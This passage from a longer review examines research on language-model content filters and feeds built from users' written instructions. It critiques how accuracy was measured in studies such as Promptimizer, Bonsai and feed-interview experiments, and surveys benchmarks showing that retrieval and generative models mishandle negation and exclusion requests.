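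An instruction such as "remove insults" therefore leaves out how strict the user is. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) estimated how much that information helps. They chose 100 people who had rated social media comments for hatefulness, ranging from very strict to very lenient, and had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, try to reproduce each person's judgements. It scored 61.8% with a single profile averaged over everyone and 74.5% with a profile of the individual. (The score is F1 averaged over hateful and acceptable comments, so it isn't comparable with the F1 figures above.) A more elaborate system, which divided the work among several specialised prompts, reached 81.5%, a smaller gain than the one from using individual profiles.

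These profiles were sets of numbers computed from people's past ratings, so the experiment doesn't test written instructions. The results may also overstate the method's accuracy. The main test covered 1,702 judgements, about 17 per person, and the people selected had made only 10 to 25 each, which suggests that some ratings were used both to build a profile and to test it. Even so, the best version wrongly flagged 311 of the 950 comments that people considered acceptable, while catching 750 of the 752 that they considered hateful.

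### Helping people correct their instructions

Some of the researchers behind the YouTube experiment later built *Promptimizer* to help people whose prompts have stopped improving. It divides an instruction into a general description, a list of things to catch and a list of things to leave alone, and adds four examples. Someone who began with "no politics" might end up with "posts about parties, elections and legislation" on the list of things to catch and "climate research, even if it mentions a government" on the list of things to leave alone.

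The model judges each comment five times, and the majority judgment stands. It reads comments in batches of five, and the software shuffles their order for every run because a comment's position and neighbours can affect the judgment. Wang and colleagues considered repeated votes for their own experiment but dropped them because users often had to wait more than five minutes for results.

Voting reduces random errors, but it makes errors more frequent where the model consistently misunderstands the user. Suppose the model agrees with the user about a comment in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. The majority of five runs will then match the user's label 94% of the time. If the model agrees with the user in only 40% of runs, the majority will match just 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

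The system also uses the votes to choose which comments the user should label first. It starts with those on which the five runs disagree, because the instruction may be ambiguous there. This is an efficient way to find edge cases the user hadn't thought about, but it is less good at finding comments the model gets wrong all five times, because the runs agree on them.

Users can also point out mistakes later. The model suggests a reason for each mistake, the software groups mistakes with similar reasons, and the model drafts changes that each add or edit one item on one of the two lists. The system tests these changes on the comments the user has already labelled and offers the ones that do best.

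The laboratory test had 16 participants, all students. Each chose to catch either political hate speech or comments that shared knowledge of food and culture. The researchers supplied a deliberately vague description of each task, so participants interpreted and refined an instruction instead of writing their own from scratch. Each participant labelled 200 comments, 100 of which were used only for the final test.

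| | First version | After three rounds with the user | After three automatic rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

(The published table appears to have the headings for accuracy and F1 the wrong way round, and the figures above correct for this. An average F1 of 0.71 is impossible with average precision of 0.71 and average recall of 0.51, because F1 can't exceed the midpoint of the two.)

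Three rounds of correction improved the filters modestly. The refined filters still missed four in ten of the comments that people wanted caught, and more than a quarter of those they caught should have been let through. Judging by the figures, participants wanted to catch roughly 40% of the test comments, so a filter that caught nothing would have been correct on about 60% of them.

The last column shows the results when an existing program, ProTeGi, revised the same first versions with no user help beyond the initial labels. It did about as well as the participants. Yet all 16 participants preferred to make the corrections themselves and rated the resulting filters as better. The researchers suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which might not show up in a test of 100 comments, but they also accept that a few memorable examples or the effort involved could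 have swayed the ratings. In either case, the mismatch between ratings and test results is a reason for caution about the praise that users of Bonsai and similar tools give in interviews.

Users' labels can also change, which complicates any test against them. One participant changed some earlier labels while refining the filter, after realising that they should never have caught those comments. Neither study had people label the same comments again a week later, which would have shown how consistent each person's labels were and so how much agreement a filter could reasonably achieve.

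### From selected comments to a real feed

In both experiments, the researchers selected comments so that about half would be relevant. Wang and colleagues used an automatic toxicity rating, and the *Promptimizer* study used a language model. Without this step, participants would have spent most of their time labelling comments that no one wanted to remove. But precision measured on these comments is much higher than it would be in an ordinary feed.

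The refined filters in the *Promptimizer* test caught roughly 15% of the comments that people did not want caught. *Promptimizer* cites an estimate that hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter. If 2% of posts were hate speech, a filter with the same error rates would have a precision of about 8%, so more than nine in ten of the posts it removed would be ones the user wanted to keep. The result should be less extreme in practice, because most posts in an ordinary feed are easier to judge than comments under a political video.

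*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to a real feed by testing DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension that hides unwanted posts on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Users explain in conversation what they dislike, and a language model (Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024) turns this into written rules that they can edit. After a week, each of the 24 participants chose ten hidden and ten visible items at random and judged whether the tool had sorted each one correctly. They judged that 173 of the 240 hidden items should have been hidden, a precision of 72%, and that 32 of the 240 visible items should have been hidden too. The researchers calculated recall as 173 out of 205, or 84%.

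That recall figure is misleading, because hidden items made up half of the sample but only about a ninth of the feed. On average, the tool processed 1,093 items per person and hid 124. If the sample is representative, about 89 of those 124 removals were correct, but 13% of the 969 visible items, or about 129, should also have been hidden. That puts recall in the actual feed at around 41%. On the same assumption, the tool wrongly hid about 4% of the posts people wanted, far less than the 15% in the *Promptimizer* test. This filter's main fault was therefore letting too much through, although the published figures suggest that it hid too much.

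The estimate also has weaknesses. Participants drew the samples themselves, and they knew the tool's decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. In the YouTube experiment, by contrast, people labelled the comments before any filter existed.

Seven of the 24 participants noticed that the tool sometimes applied a rule too broadly. One had asked not to see anything about relations between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and the tool hid parts of a novel she was enjoying. Her instruction was clear enough and literally covered the novel. She realized she needed an exception for fiction only because the tool let her inspect what it had hidden, and she changed the rule to add one.

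*Promptimizer* also reports a test outside the laboratory, in which ten YouTube creators spent three weeks using the method in Puffin, a tool for managing comments. They made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments such as spam or personal attacks and 18 for welcome ones such as ideas for new videos. The creators rated the filters highly, and six were interested in continuing. But the study did not measure accuracy, and the creators mainly reviewed comments that their filters had caught, so the study gives little evidence of what the filters missed. Missing context was a problem here too. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught insults that two viewers were exchanging, because it had no access to the thread. The model cost $20 to $30 per person per week, even though the researchers loaded only the latest 1,000 comments from each channel at the start.

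A newer field study, *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), inferred errors from users' actions instead of asking them to label posts. For a week, 19 people used a filter called MAP-V, which reads images as well as text, on two Chinese platforms. The study reports 96% precision and 73% recall. It counted every removal as correct unless the user appealed against it, and counted a missed exclusion only when the user added a new filter. A user who never checks the hidden posts therefore raises the measured precision, and someone who scrolls past ten unwanted posts before adding a filter is counted as having seen only one.

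The same paper includes a much harder test on 473 items that the researchers chose because they were confusing. A text-only model had precision of 25% and recall of 74%, while MAP-V had 61% and 87%. Two experts labeled the items, agreeing on 79% of them (a kappa of only 0.30) and settling the rest by discussion. The results measure how well a filter handles difficult cases on which people disagree, not how often an ordinary user would see a mistake.

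No published study seems to have tested a 2026 model on people's own written instructions against those people's labels. The best direct evidence comes from a late-2023 model, tested on comments rather than a feed, and mostly on requests to remove abuse rather than a topic. Current models would probably keep "Jessica is the best" and remove a comment the user had pasted in as an example. They could also judge relevance if the system gave them a transcript of the video. But a newer model can't predict any better than GPT-4 could whether a particular person minds the word "fool", unless that person's instruction or past labels reveal it.

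## Ratings of whole feeds built from written instructions

Two research teams have built complete feeds from written instructions and had people rate the posts, so their results reflect gathering and ranking as well as filtering. For Bonsai, raters compared posts with a stranger's written preferences. In the feed elicitation experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people rated the results of their own instructions.

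### Strangers checking Bonsai's feeds

El Malki and colleagues picked 14 Bonsai feeds at random and had seven annotators judge 60 posts each, for a total of 420 judgements, or about 30 per feed. The annotators rated 70% of the posts relevant or better, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts that the system should have excluded. These groups cover 93% of the posts. An eighth annotator's ratings agreed well with theirs (kappa = 0.77).

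That level of agreement suggests that the written preferences were clear enough for strangers to interpret them similarly. It doesn't show that the feeds' owners would have agreed with the annotators. If an owner disliked posts about job openings but never thought to exclude them, an annotator had no reason to object to one. The test therefore measures only how well the system followed the written preferences.

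Some of the 16% may not be model errors. Bonsai's system prompt favours including neutral posts, so a model that follows it will let through posts that match none of the user's preferences. The ranking setting affects how many of these posts the user notices. "Focused" gives most weight to relevance and should push neutral posts down, but "Fresh" favours new posts, so a neutral post could appear near the top.

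The 7% of displayed posts that should not have been there is closer to a rate of missed exclusions. However, it is an average over all the feeds, and the owners of only 15 of the study's 36 feeds had asked to remove or reduce anything. If the 14 feeds were typical, and only feeds with such requests could contain missed exclusions, the rate in those feeds would be about 17%. The true figure is probably lower, because Bonsai also suggests its own limits, so other feeds can contain missed exclusions too.

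Recall can't be calculated from these ratings. Suppose a feed displays 1,000 posts, 70 of which should have been excluded. If the filter had already removed 630 other posts that matched the exclusions, its recall would be 90%. If it had removed only 70 such posts, its recall would be 50%. The annotators' ratings would be the same in both cases.

The test is no better at detecting wrongful removals. The annotators apparently saw only posts that had reached the feeds. The paper doesn't mention a sample of hidden posts, and the annotators had no label for a post that the filter had wrongly removed. A filter that hides too much can even score better on a test like this. For example, if a user wants 700 of 1,000 candidate posts, and a lenient filter hides only 100 unwanted posts, 78% of the posts it shows are wanted. If a strict filter hides 250 unwanted posts and 350 wanted ones, that share rises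 to 88%, even though the filter has hidden half of the posts the user wanted.

Much larger tests can have the same limitation. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets Instagram users add and suppress interests. An AI judge rated 87.2% of sampled recommendations as on topic, but the sample included only videos that the system had delivered for an interest the user had declared.

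### An interview compared with a text box

Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States who regularly used X. Each person chose one kind of feed, such as news or humour, and described in a text box what posts they wanted to see. This description produced the baseline feed. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of two ways of writing a second description:

- In the interview condition, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5) asked about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, aiming for two or three questions on each. People marked each preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model wrote up the answers as a detailed specification, which they could correct.
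- In the written guidance condition, people got another text box, with advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while reading it, and what to prioritise or avoid.

The same software, also running on GPT-5, built a feed from each description. It searched 10,000 Bluesky posts, and another 10,000 if the first batch contained fewer than 100 that might be relevant. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from their two feeds side by side. They rated every post on a seven-point scale and said which feed they preferred overall.

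| | Interview | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline feed | 29% | 28% |

People also liked more of the individual posts after an interview (56%, up from 50% in the baseline feed) and disliked fewer (22%, down from 28%). In a feed of 20 posts, that is roughly one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. The effect is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 for the overall preference and 0.002 for the post ratings).

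Written guidance made no significant difference to either measure, even though it reminded people to think about what to avoid and the baseline text box asked only what they wanted to see. Many people barely changed their description, and some found that most of the posts in their two feeds were the same. One participant didn't know what to write and felt "afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow". Putting a few tips above a product's text box probably won't improve users' instructions much.

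### What the questions brought out

One participant's feeds illustrate the articulation gap. The original description listed live game updates, scores, highlights, injury reports and trade rumours, along with statistics and historical facts "regarding different sports". When the interviewer asked which sports or leagues mattered, the participant named the NFL, NBA, MLB and UFC. The new specification excluded posts about anything else unless they clearly related to one of those leagues. The participant much preferred the second feed because most of the first had been about soccer.

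The classifier made no mistake in the first feed, since the participant had asked for different sports and soccer is a sport. The participant gave the missing preference in answer to one question.

Interviews also identified exclusions that people hadn't thought to write. Participants were glad to be rid of posts about flag burning, self-promotion and, in one case, a sick dog. Few people would list these when describing a feed from scratch. The interviewer suggested kinds of posts to exclude. For example, it asked one person who wanted medical news about sensational claims of a cure and political rants about health policy. Recognising an unwanted kind of post in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions or pasted them into their answers.

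Someone who accepts a suggested exclusion may have had no view on the subject until the model raised it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people often form preferences during an interview, and that the suggestions help shape them. They also found that people sometimes answer questions they don't care about, which can lead the system to give weak preferences too much weight.

The sports feed shows how this can happen. The participant had marked the choice of leagues as "preferred", the middle of the three levels, but the specification had the classifier avoid other sports entirely. This participant was happy with the result, but another fan of the same four leagues might have wanted to see an occasional Olympic final.

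### When more detail makes a feed worse

Nearly three in ten of the people interviewed preferred the baseline feed, which was built from their first, unaided description. Many of them complained that the interview feed lacked variety. One called it "extremely repetitive", while others found the baseline feed broader or more balanced.

Others complained of irrelevant posts, even though the interview feed had a more detailed specification. One participant asked for Star Wars posts in both descriptions, but the baseline feed contained more of them, and some posts in the interview feed seemed unrelated to the request. Popowski and colleagues attribute such cases partly to a shortage of suitable posts. For example, if 200 of the 20,000 posts concern the user's topic, and the interview adds four independent requirements that are each met by half of those posts, only about 12 posts meet all four.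 The feed has 20 places, so the other eight go to posts that don't fully match the request. A few participants got no posts.

The collection was small compared with everything on Bluesky, so the experiment probably exaggerates the shortage of posts on popular topics. But a live feed doesn't necessarily have more to choose from. PILOT, for example, has a limit of 2,000 posts.

Extra detail can also obscure the preference that matters most. In an earlier version of the study, with 102 participants, one person asked for positive posts that would help them grow and learn, perhaps about new places and interesting ideas. The interview turned to fashion and produced about 170 words on how high-fashion workshops operate. The participant preferred the baseline feed because it had more positive posts. The longer specification lost the emphasis that a short description gives to its few wishes by leaving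 everything else out.

Participants in the earlier study approved of 67% of the posts in interview feeds and disapproved of 13%, compared with 60% and 20% in the baseline feeds. But when they compared whole feeds, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% the baseline. Strong preferences for either feed were more common after interviews than after written guidance. People whose first description was already specific tended to prefer the baseline, though this pattern was weak. An interview seems most useful to people who have left out something important, and it can make the feed worse when they haven't.

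The split between post ratings and feed preferences suggests that tests that score only single posts can miss what people think of the whole feed. A person may like each of 20 posts about the same player trade and still dislike the feed. The classifier scores every post separately, and the researchers told the interviewer not to ask about the balance between different kinds of posts. The problem also arose in the second study by Goyal and colleagues, where six of the ten participants wanted more variety or balance, but none of the three versions of the tool let them ask for it directly. One participant wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

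After the earlier study, the researchers added the three levels of importance and told the interviewer to suggest only kinds of posts that commonly appear on X or Bluesky. These changes may explain the better result in the main experiment, but the two studies also differed in size and in how people rated posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the 22% can tell us

Each person's two feeds came from the same classifier and the same collection of posts, so any systematic difference between the feeds should come from the instructions, apart from any effect the interview had on how people judged them. A developer can therefore improve a feed without changing the model that sorts the posts.

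It is less clear what made the instructions better. The interview added information about the user, but it also turned that information into a scoring guide that described the best posts (0.8 to 1.0), acceptable ones (0.3 to 0.5) and those to avoid (0), with examples of each. The quality classifier apparently received the manual descriptions as people had written them. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the layout of the text. The written guidance condition doesn't rule this out because it produced no scoring guide. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a condition in which a model rewrites the first description as a scoring guide without asking the user anything.

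People still disliked 22% of the posts in the interview feeds. The feeds contained the posts that the classifier had ranked highest, so people would probably dislike a larger share of lower-ranked posts. The ratings reflect several causes, so the 22% is not the classifier's error rate.

A shortage of suitable posts is one of them. In the earlier study, Popowski and colleagues looked at eight cases in which people complained of irrelevant posts in the interview feed. In four, the classifier had given those posts markedly lower scores than the ones in the baseline feed, and in two more the difference was small. The classifier had apparently scored the posts correctly as a poor fit, and the system showed them because it had nothing better. Eight cases are too few to give a rate, but checking the scores can help identify the cause of a complaint. A low score for a disliked post points to a shortage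 of suitable posts, while a high score points to an error by the model or a gap in the specification.

A change in people's standards is another possible cause. Everyone wrote the baseline description before the researchers assigned them to a condition, so the baseline feeds should have been equally good in both groups. But people who had been interviewed rated the posts in their baseline feed lower. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the written guidance group. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by forcing them to think about what they wanted. The side-by-side display could also explain the lower ratings, since a mediocre post may look worse next to a better feed. In either case, a dislike partly reflects the circumstances of the rating.

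Expectations may have pushed the ratings the other way. The software randomised which feed appeared first and didn't label them, but people could probably recognise the feed that reflected their answers. While the software was still building the feeds, those who had been interviewed rated their success at describing what they wanted at 17.1 out of 20, compared with 15.1 for written guidance. The researchers acknowledge that someone who thinks an interview went well may be inclined to like the resulting feed. All the ratings came from a single session, so they don't show whether people would have felt the same after a week with the feed.

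A dislike unrelated to scarcity or expectations still isn't necessarily a missed exclusion. People could dislike a post because it was dull or badly written, and the rating scale had no separate option for a post that broke an instruction. The 22% therefore can't be compared with Bonsai's 7% to estimate how much people leave out of their instructions. The two figures also come from different systems and models, and they measure different things. Researchers could measure the gap directly if owners and strangers judged the same posts from the same feeds. A post that the owner rejects but the stranger considers a good match for the text would suggest that the instruction left something out, while a post that both reject as breaking the instruction would suggest that the system failed to follow it.

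Such a test should also include hidden posts, because the interview specifications contained many more exclusions and penalties than the descriptions people wrote themselves, and so had more ways to remove posts the user would have enjoyed. The experiment measured how much those extra rules reduced disliked posts, but not how many wanted posts they removed.

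## Laboratory tests of negation and exclusion

When an unwanted post appears in a feed, it's hard to tell whether the system misread a negation in the user's request or had nothing better to show. Laboratory tests can isolate the misreading. Researchers write two requests that differ only in a negation, or pair one request with two documents, one of which it rules out, and check whether the system responds correctly. The right answer is usually clear in advance, so researchers don't have to guess what a user meant. But most of these tests use encyclopedia articles and factual questions instead of social media posts.

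### Why naming a topic attracts it

An instruction to leave out politics has to mention politics. A system that compares texts by their embeddings gives that mention much more weight than the "no" in front of it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. It uses the embedding model MPNet to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The scores are cosine similarities.

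| What the other sentence asserts | MPNet | MPNet after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax (a flat denial) | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Its reality is beyond doubt (an emphatic agreement) | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet rated the flat denial as closer to the original sentence than it did the emphatic agreement. Truong and colleagues say this happens because embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words that usually surround it, and people use "real" and "a hoax" in very similar sentences. The last column shows the scores after the researchers trained the model on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions.

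*The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured the same weakness in models that match written queries to sound recordings, and found that negating a query moved its embedding only 30% as far as replacing its content did.

In another audio study, adding an exclusion made the results worse. In *Omni-Embed-Audio*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran queries such as "male speech without a female voice", then ran them again with the exclusion removed. For each query, they picked a wanted recording and a similar one that the exclusion ruled out. Without the exclusion, their model ranked the wanted recording an average of 55 places above the other. With it, the gap shrank to about 23 places, and it also shrank in the three other models they tested. The word "without" had some effect, because shuffling the words of the full queries put the unwanted recording ahead on average. But the effect was too weak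 to offset how much the words "female voice" raised the unwanted recording's ranking.

The test used recordings rather than posts, and the pairs were deliberately confusable. Still, if a system turns a whole request into a single embedding, someone who adds "no politics" to a request for local news could get more politics.

### Three ways to match an instruction with a post

A system can compare an instruction with a post in three main ways:

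- An embedding model reads the instruction and the post separately, and the software compares the two lists of numbers.
- A cross-encoder reads the two texts together and returns a score. The word "no" can then affect how the model treats each word of the post.
- A generative model receives both texts in a prompt and writes a verdict, or puts several posts in order.

The first method handles exclusions worst but needs by far the least computation. For 1,000 users with one instruction each and 2,000 candidate posts, a model that creates separate embeddings reads each of the 3,000 texts once. The software then makes two million comparisons using simple arithmetic. A model that reads the instruction and post together has to run two million times. Each new post adds one model run with separate embeddings and 1,000 when the model reads the texts together. This is why large feeds tend to use embeddings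 at least to gather candidates.

### NevIR and ExcluIR

Two older benchmarks showed that search systems handled negation badly. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation. According to one document, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", while the altered version included those countries. Crowdworkers wrote two questions for each pair, one that only the first document answered and one that only the second did. A system passed a pair if it ranked the right document first for both questions.

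A system passes only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so random ordering passes 25% of the time. Most of the systems did worse than that, and none of the embedding models scored above 12%. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times, so it gets one question wrong and always fails. Three people who each tried ten pairs got them all right.

*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a topic exclusion because the negation is in the request. ChatGPT wrote queries for pairs of related encyclopedia articles, each asking for information from one article while rejecting the other. For example, one query asks for the location of one airport "without bringing up" another. Seventeen workers checked and corrected the queries, leaving 3,452. The main measure is how often a system ranks the wanted article above the rejected one, and chance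 is 50%. Systems trained on the same collection of articles scored between 51% and 57%. Training on a more varied set of real questions helped, but the best result was only 68%.

A system can pass ExcluIR's test by ranking the wanted article first and the rejected one second, but a feed user would then see both. The queries also name a particular person, place or work, whereas a feed user might want to exclude a topic like "politics", which has no clear boundary. ExcluIR can therefore show that a system misses an exclusion, but a good score doesn't show that the system could apply a broad one.

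Users can express an exclusion in many ways, and the benchmarks cover them unevenly. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, distinguish several types:

| Type | How it works | Example for a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | "no", "not", "none" | "no politics" |
| Exclusion | "except", "besides" | "anything except politics" |
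| Affixal | a prefix or suffix | "non-political posts" |
| Implicit | a verb or noun with a negative meaning | "avoid politics" |
| Contrasting | a pair of opposites | "funny posts", as opposed to serious ones |

Researchers used a language model to help sort the benchmarks by type. More than 81% of ExcluIR fell under exclusion, while NevIR consisted mostly of sentential, affixal and implicit negation.

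On data that Petcu and colleagues generated, systems had more trouble with words like "besides" than with other types of negation. But human annotators passed only about 66% of these pairs and disagreed most about the "besides" cases, so some of the difficulty probably came from the test material. On ExcluIR, systems scored about the same whichever wording the query used. These results give little reason to advise users to write "no politics" instead of "anything except politics".

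### Which newer systems improved

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the NevIR test and added newer systems. The table gives the best score for each way of matching.

| Way of matching | Original test, 2023 | With newer systems, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% (a model from Jina) |
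| Generative model asked to rank | not tested | 77.3% (OpenAI's o3-mini) |

Scores varied widely between models. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%, which is still below chance, and a small generative model, Qwen2 1.5B, scored 11.4%. Using a generative model is therefore not enough to handle negation well. Larger generative models did better, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did best. Its errors tended to be on harder pairs, such as one that depended on whether an invitation to an informal exhibition counted as official. GPT-4o improved from 70.1% to 76.9% when the prompt included five worked examples, but the much smaller Mistral 7B got worse.

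These generative models are more than a year old, and the strongest current ones would probably score higher. The cost of running them is a more lasting obstacle, and Van den Elsen and colleagues considered them practical only for reordering a short list at the end of a search.

Retraining the cheaper embedding models helps, but the gains are narrow and it can make ordinary search worse. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four kinds of system on NevIR or ExcluIR and tested each on the other. Only the cross-encoder improved on the benchmark it wasn't trained on. The further training by Truong and colleagues raised MPNet's NevIR score from 8% to 41%, but its ExcluIR score rose only from 69% to 73%, and its average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43 to 36. A feed using such a model might leave out more of the posts people asked not to see but get worse at finding the ones they asked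 for.

Newer embedding models still have difficulty with negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) took six document collections and added rewritten documents that negated facts in the originals. It measured the share of a topic's key facts that appeared in the top 20 results. With two recent models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, that share fell by 7 to 27 percentage points when the negated documents were added. The newer models were no more resistant to the problem than a traditional keyword search, which lost 5 to 23 points.

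### Scoring the excluded topic separately

If the trouble comes from putting wanted and unwanted topics into the same embedding, a system can separate them first. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, published a method in August 2026 that does this without retraining anything. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the query and extracts the part the user wants to avoid, which the researchers call the trap. The software then scores each document as

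S(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, q_trap)

where s is the similarity between a document and a text, d is the document, q is the full query, q_trap is the trap, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The language model runs once per query and never reads the documents, so the method stays cheap.

Kim and colleagues tested it on ExcluIR, searching all 90,406 articles instead of comparing two. The table shows how often the article the user had ruled out appeared in the top five results.

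| Embedding model | No penalty | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | 87.9% | 67.5% | 54.3% |
| OpenAI, large | 88.6% | 68.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 72.8% | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 73.6% | 54.1% | 43.5% |

In all these settings, the wanted article stayed in the top five for 93% to 94% of queries. The penalty therefore removed many unwanted results with almost no loss of wanted articles. A much stronger penalty, β = 1, cut the average share of unwanted results to between 3% and 4%, but the share of wanted articles found fell to between 78% and 84%.

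At the moderate settings, E-SENS works as a soft preference and would not satisfy someone who wanted a hard exclusion. Even with β = 0.3, the excluded article reached the top five in roughly two-fifths to more than half of the queries.

The formula also works only if the query contains something the user wants. If the whole instruction is "no politics", the embedding of q is close to that of "politics", which is also the trap, so S(d) is roughly (1 − β) times a post's similarity to "politics". For any β below 1, political posts still rank highest. A feed would need to replace the first term with a score that doesn't depend on the exclusion, such as similarity to the user's chosen topics. PILOT avoids the problem by matching only the excluded term, with a stricter threshold than it uses for inclusions.

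Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a passing mention from a main subject. They inspected wanted articles that the penalty had pushed down and found that some mentioned the excluded subject only incidentally, such as a film's page with an excluded actor in its cast list. An embedding combines everything in a document into one list of numbers, so the runner's complaint about a campaign rally makes the whole marathon post somewhat more similar to "politics". A post mainly about a dull council meeting might get the same score. The researchers suggest checking individual passages, which would take more computation per post.

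### When a model repeats the answer it should avoid

Generative models read the instruction and the post together, but they can mishandle negation too. In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images, negating the questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". If a model answered the ordinary question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.

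The eight models repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did worst and Gemma 3 27B did best. The other open models were two smaller versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 9B and OLMo 3 7B. Of the two recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether answers matched. On a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time, so bad scoring is unlikely to explain the rates. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

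Yoon and colleagues then examined what happens inside four of the open models when they answer a negated question correctly. The model weakens its retrieval of the original answer, "Madrid", but keeps the information that the answer should be a city. At the same time, it boosts a default answer of that kind, such as "Paris". By contrast, accounts of human negation suggest that people use the original answer to work out what to rule out.

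This process can fail in two ways. First, the weakening may be too slight to overcome an answer the model is confident about. The models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident. In Gemma 3 12B, one component's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Second, the answer the model favours may be the one it has to avoid. A model that favours "Paris" should have particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?"

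In both failures, the model detects the negation, but the negation has too little effect on its output. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found compatible evidence using a different method. Models responded internally to negation even when their answers were wrong, and disabling parts of the network that acted as shortcuts improved their accuracy on negated prompts.

Yoon and colleagues strengthen the model's existing response to negation. Their training method takes the change that a negation causes in the scores of possible answers and enlarges it until a different answer scores highest. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the new answer's lead must be. The model then learns to reproduce the resulting scores, with a penalty for changing how it answers ordinary questions.

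After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 97% of cases on the benchmark used for training, up from 58%. On the other five benchmarks, the rate rose from 47% to 85%, and average performance on general tests barely changed. Direct preference optimization, a standard alternative, made the model change nearly all its answers, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Developers can use the new method only on models they can train, which excludes most feed builders who rent a commercial model.

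### From capital cities to posts

The 37% to 71% figures don't show how often a feed will ignore "no politics". To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to produce an answer, and nearly any other city will do. A filter is given the post and only has to choose between keeping and removing it. The question is also less natural than "no politics". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous but accepted unnatural ones, and a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a slip.

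Tests of yes-or-no questions are closer to a filter's task. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short logic problems. For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be? The researchers also asked the questions in negated form ("Is it false that…?"), which reverses the correct answer. Accuracy on the two forms differed by up to 64 percentage points. Most models also leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the question. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance both on questions where the correct answer was "yes" and on those where it was "no".

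Judging what a post is about takes less logic than these problems do. But *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found a similar failure in classification, which is even closer to sorting posts. It tested small models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Companies began releasing such models in 2026 for jobs including content moderation, and their low cost would make them attractive for filtering feeds. The yes-or-no tasks included judging whether a contract clause contained a particular kind of unfair term. When the researchers negated the question, every one of these models failed to take the change into account, even though the same answer can't be right for both a question and its negation.

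### Asking a positive question

The simplest way around this problem is to avoid asking the model a negative question. A system can turn "no politics" into "Is this post about politics?", ask the model that about each post, and have ordinary code remove every post that gets a "yes". The model then only has to recognise a topic, and the removal step always works the same way.

Existing systems differ in how close they come to this. Bonsai's model has to recognise that a post matches a "never show" topic and then reverse that match by returning "no". Wang and colleagues tested personal filters that asked GPT-4 a positive question, whether a comment fitted a description of what the user didn't want, but the filters still flagged harmless uses of "shoot" as threats. A positive question keeps the model from misreading a negation, but the model can still misread the post, and the user's instruction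 can still be vague.

It doesn't remove a model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" either, but it changes which errors result. If a model leans towards "yes", asking "Is this post about politics?" will wrongly remove more posts, while asking "Is this post free of politics?" will let more political posts through. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of nearly 38,000 question variations on legal texts, in which models leaned towards "no" in English. Such a model would let more political posts through when asked the first question. A developer would have to test the chosen model on both political and non-political posts.

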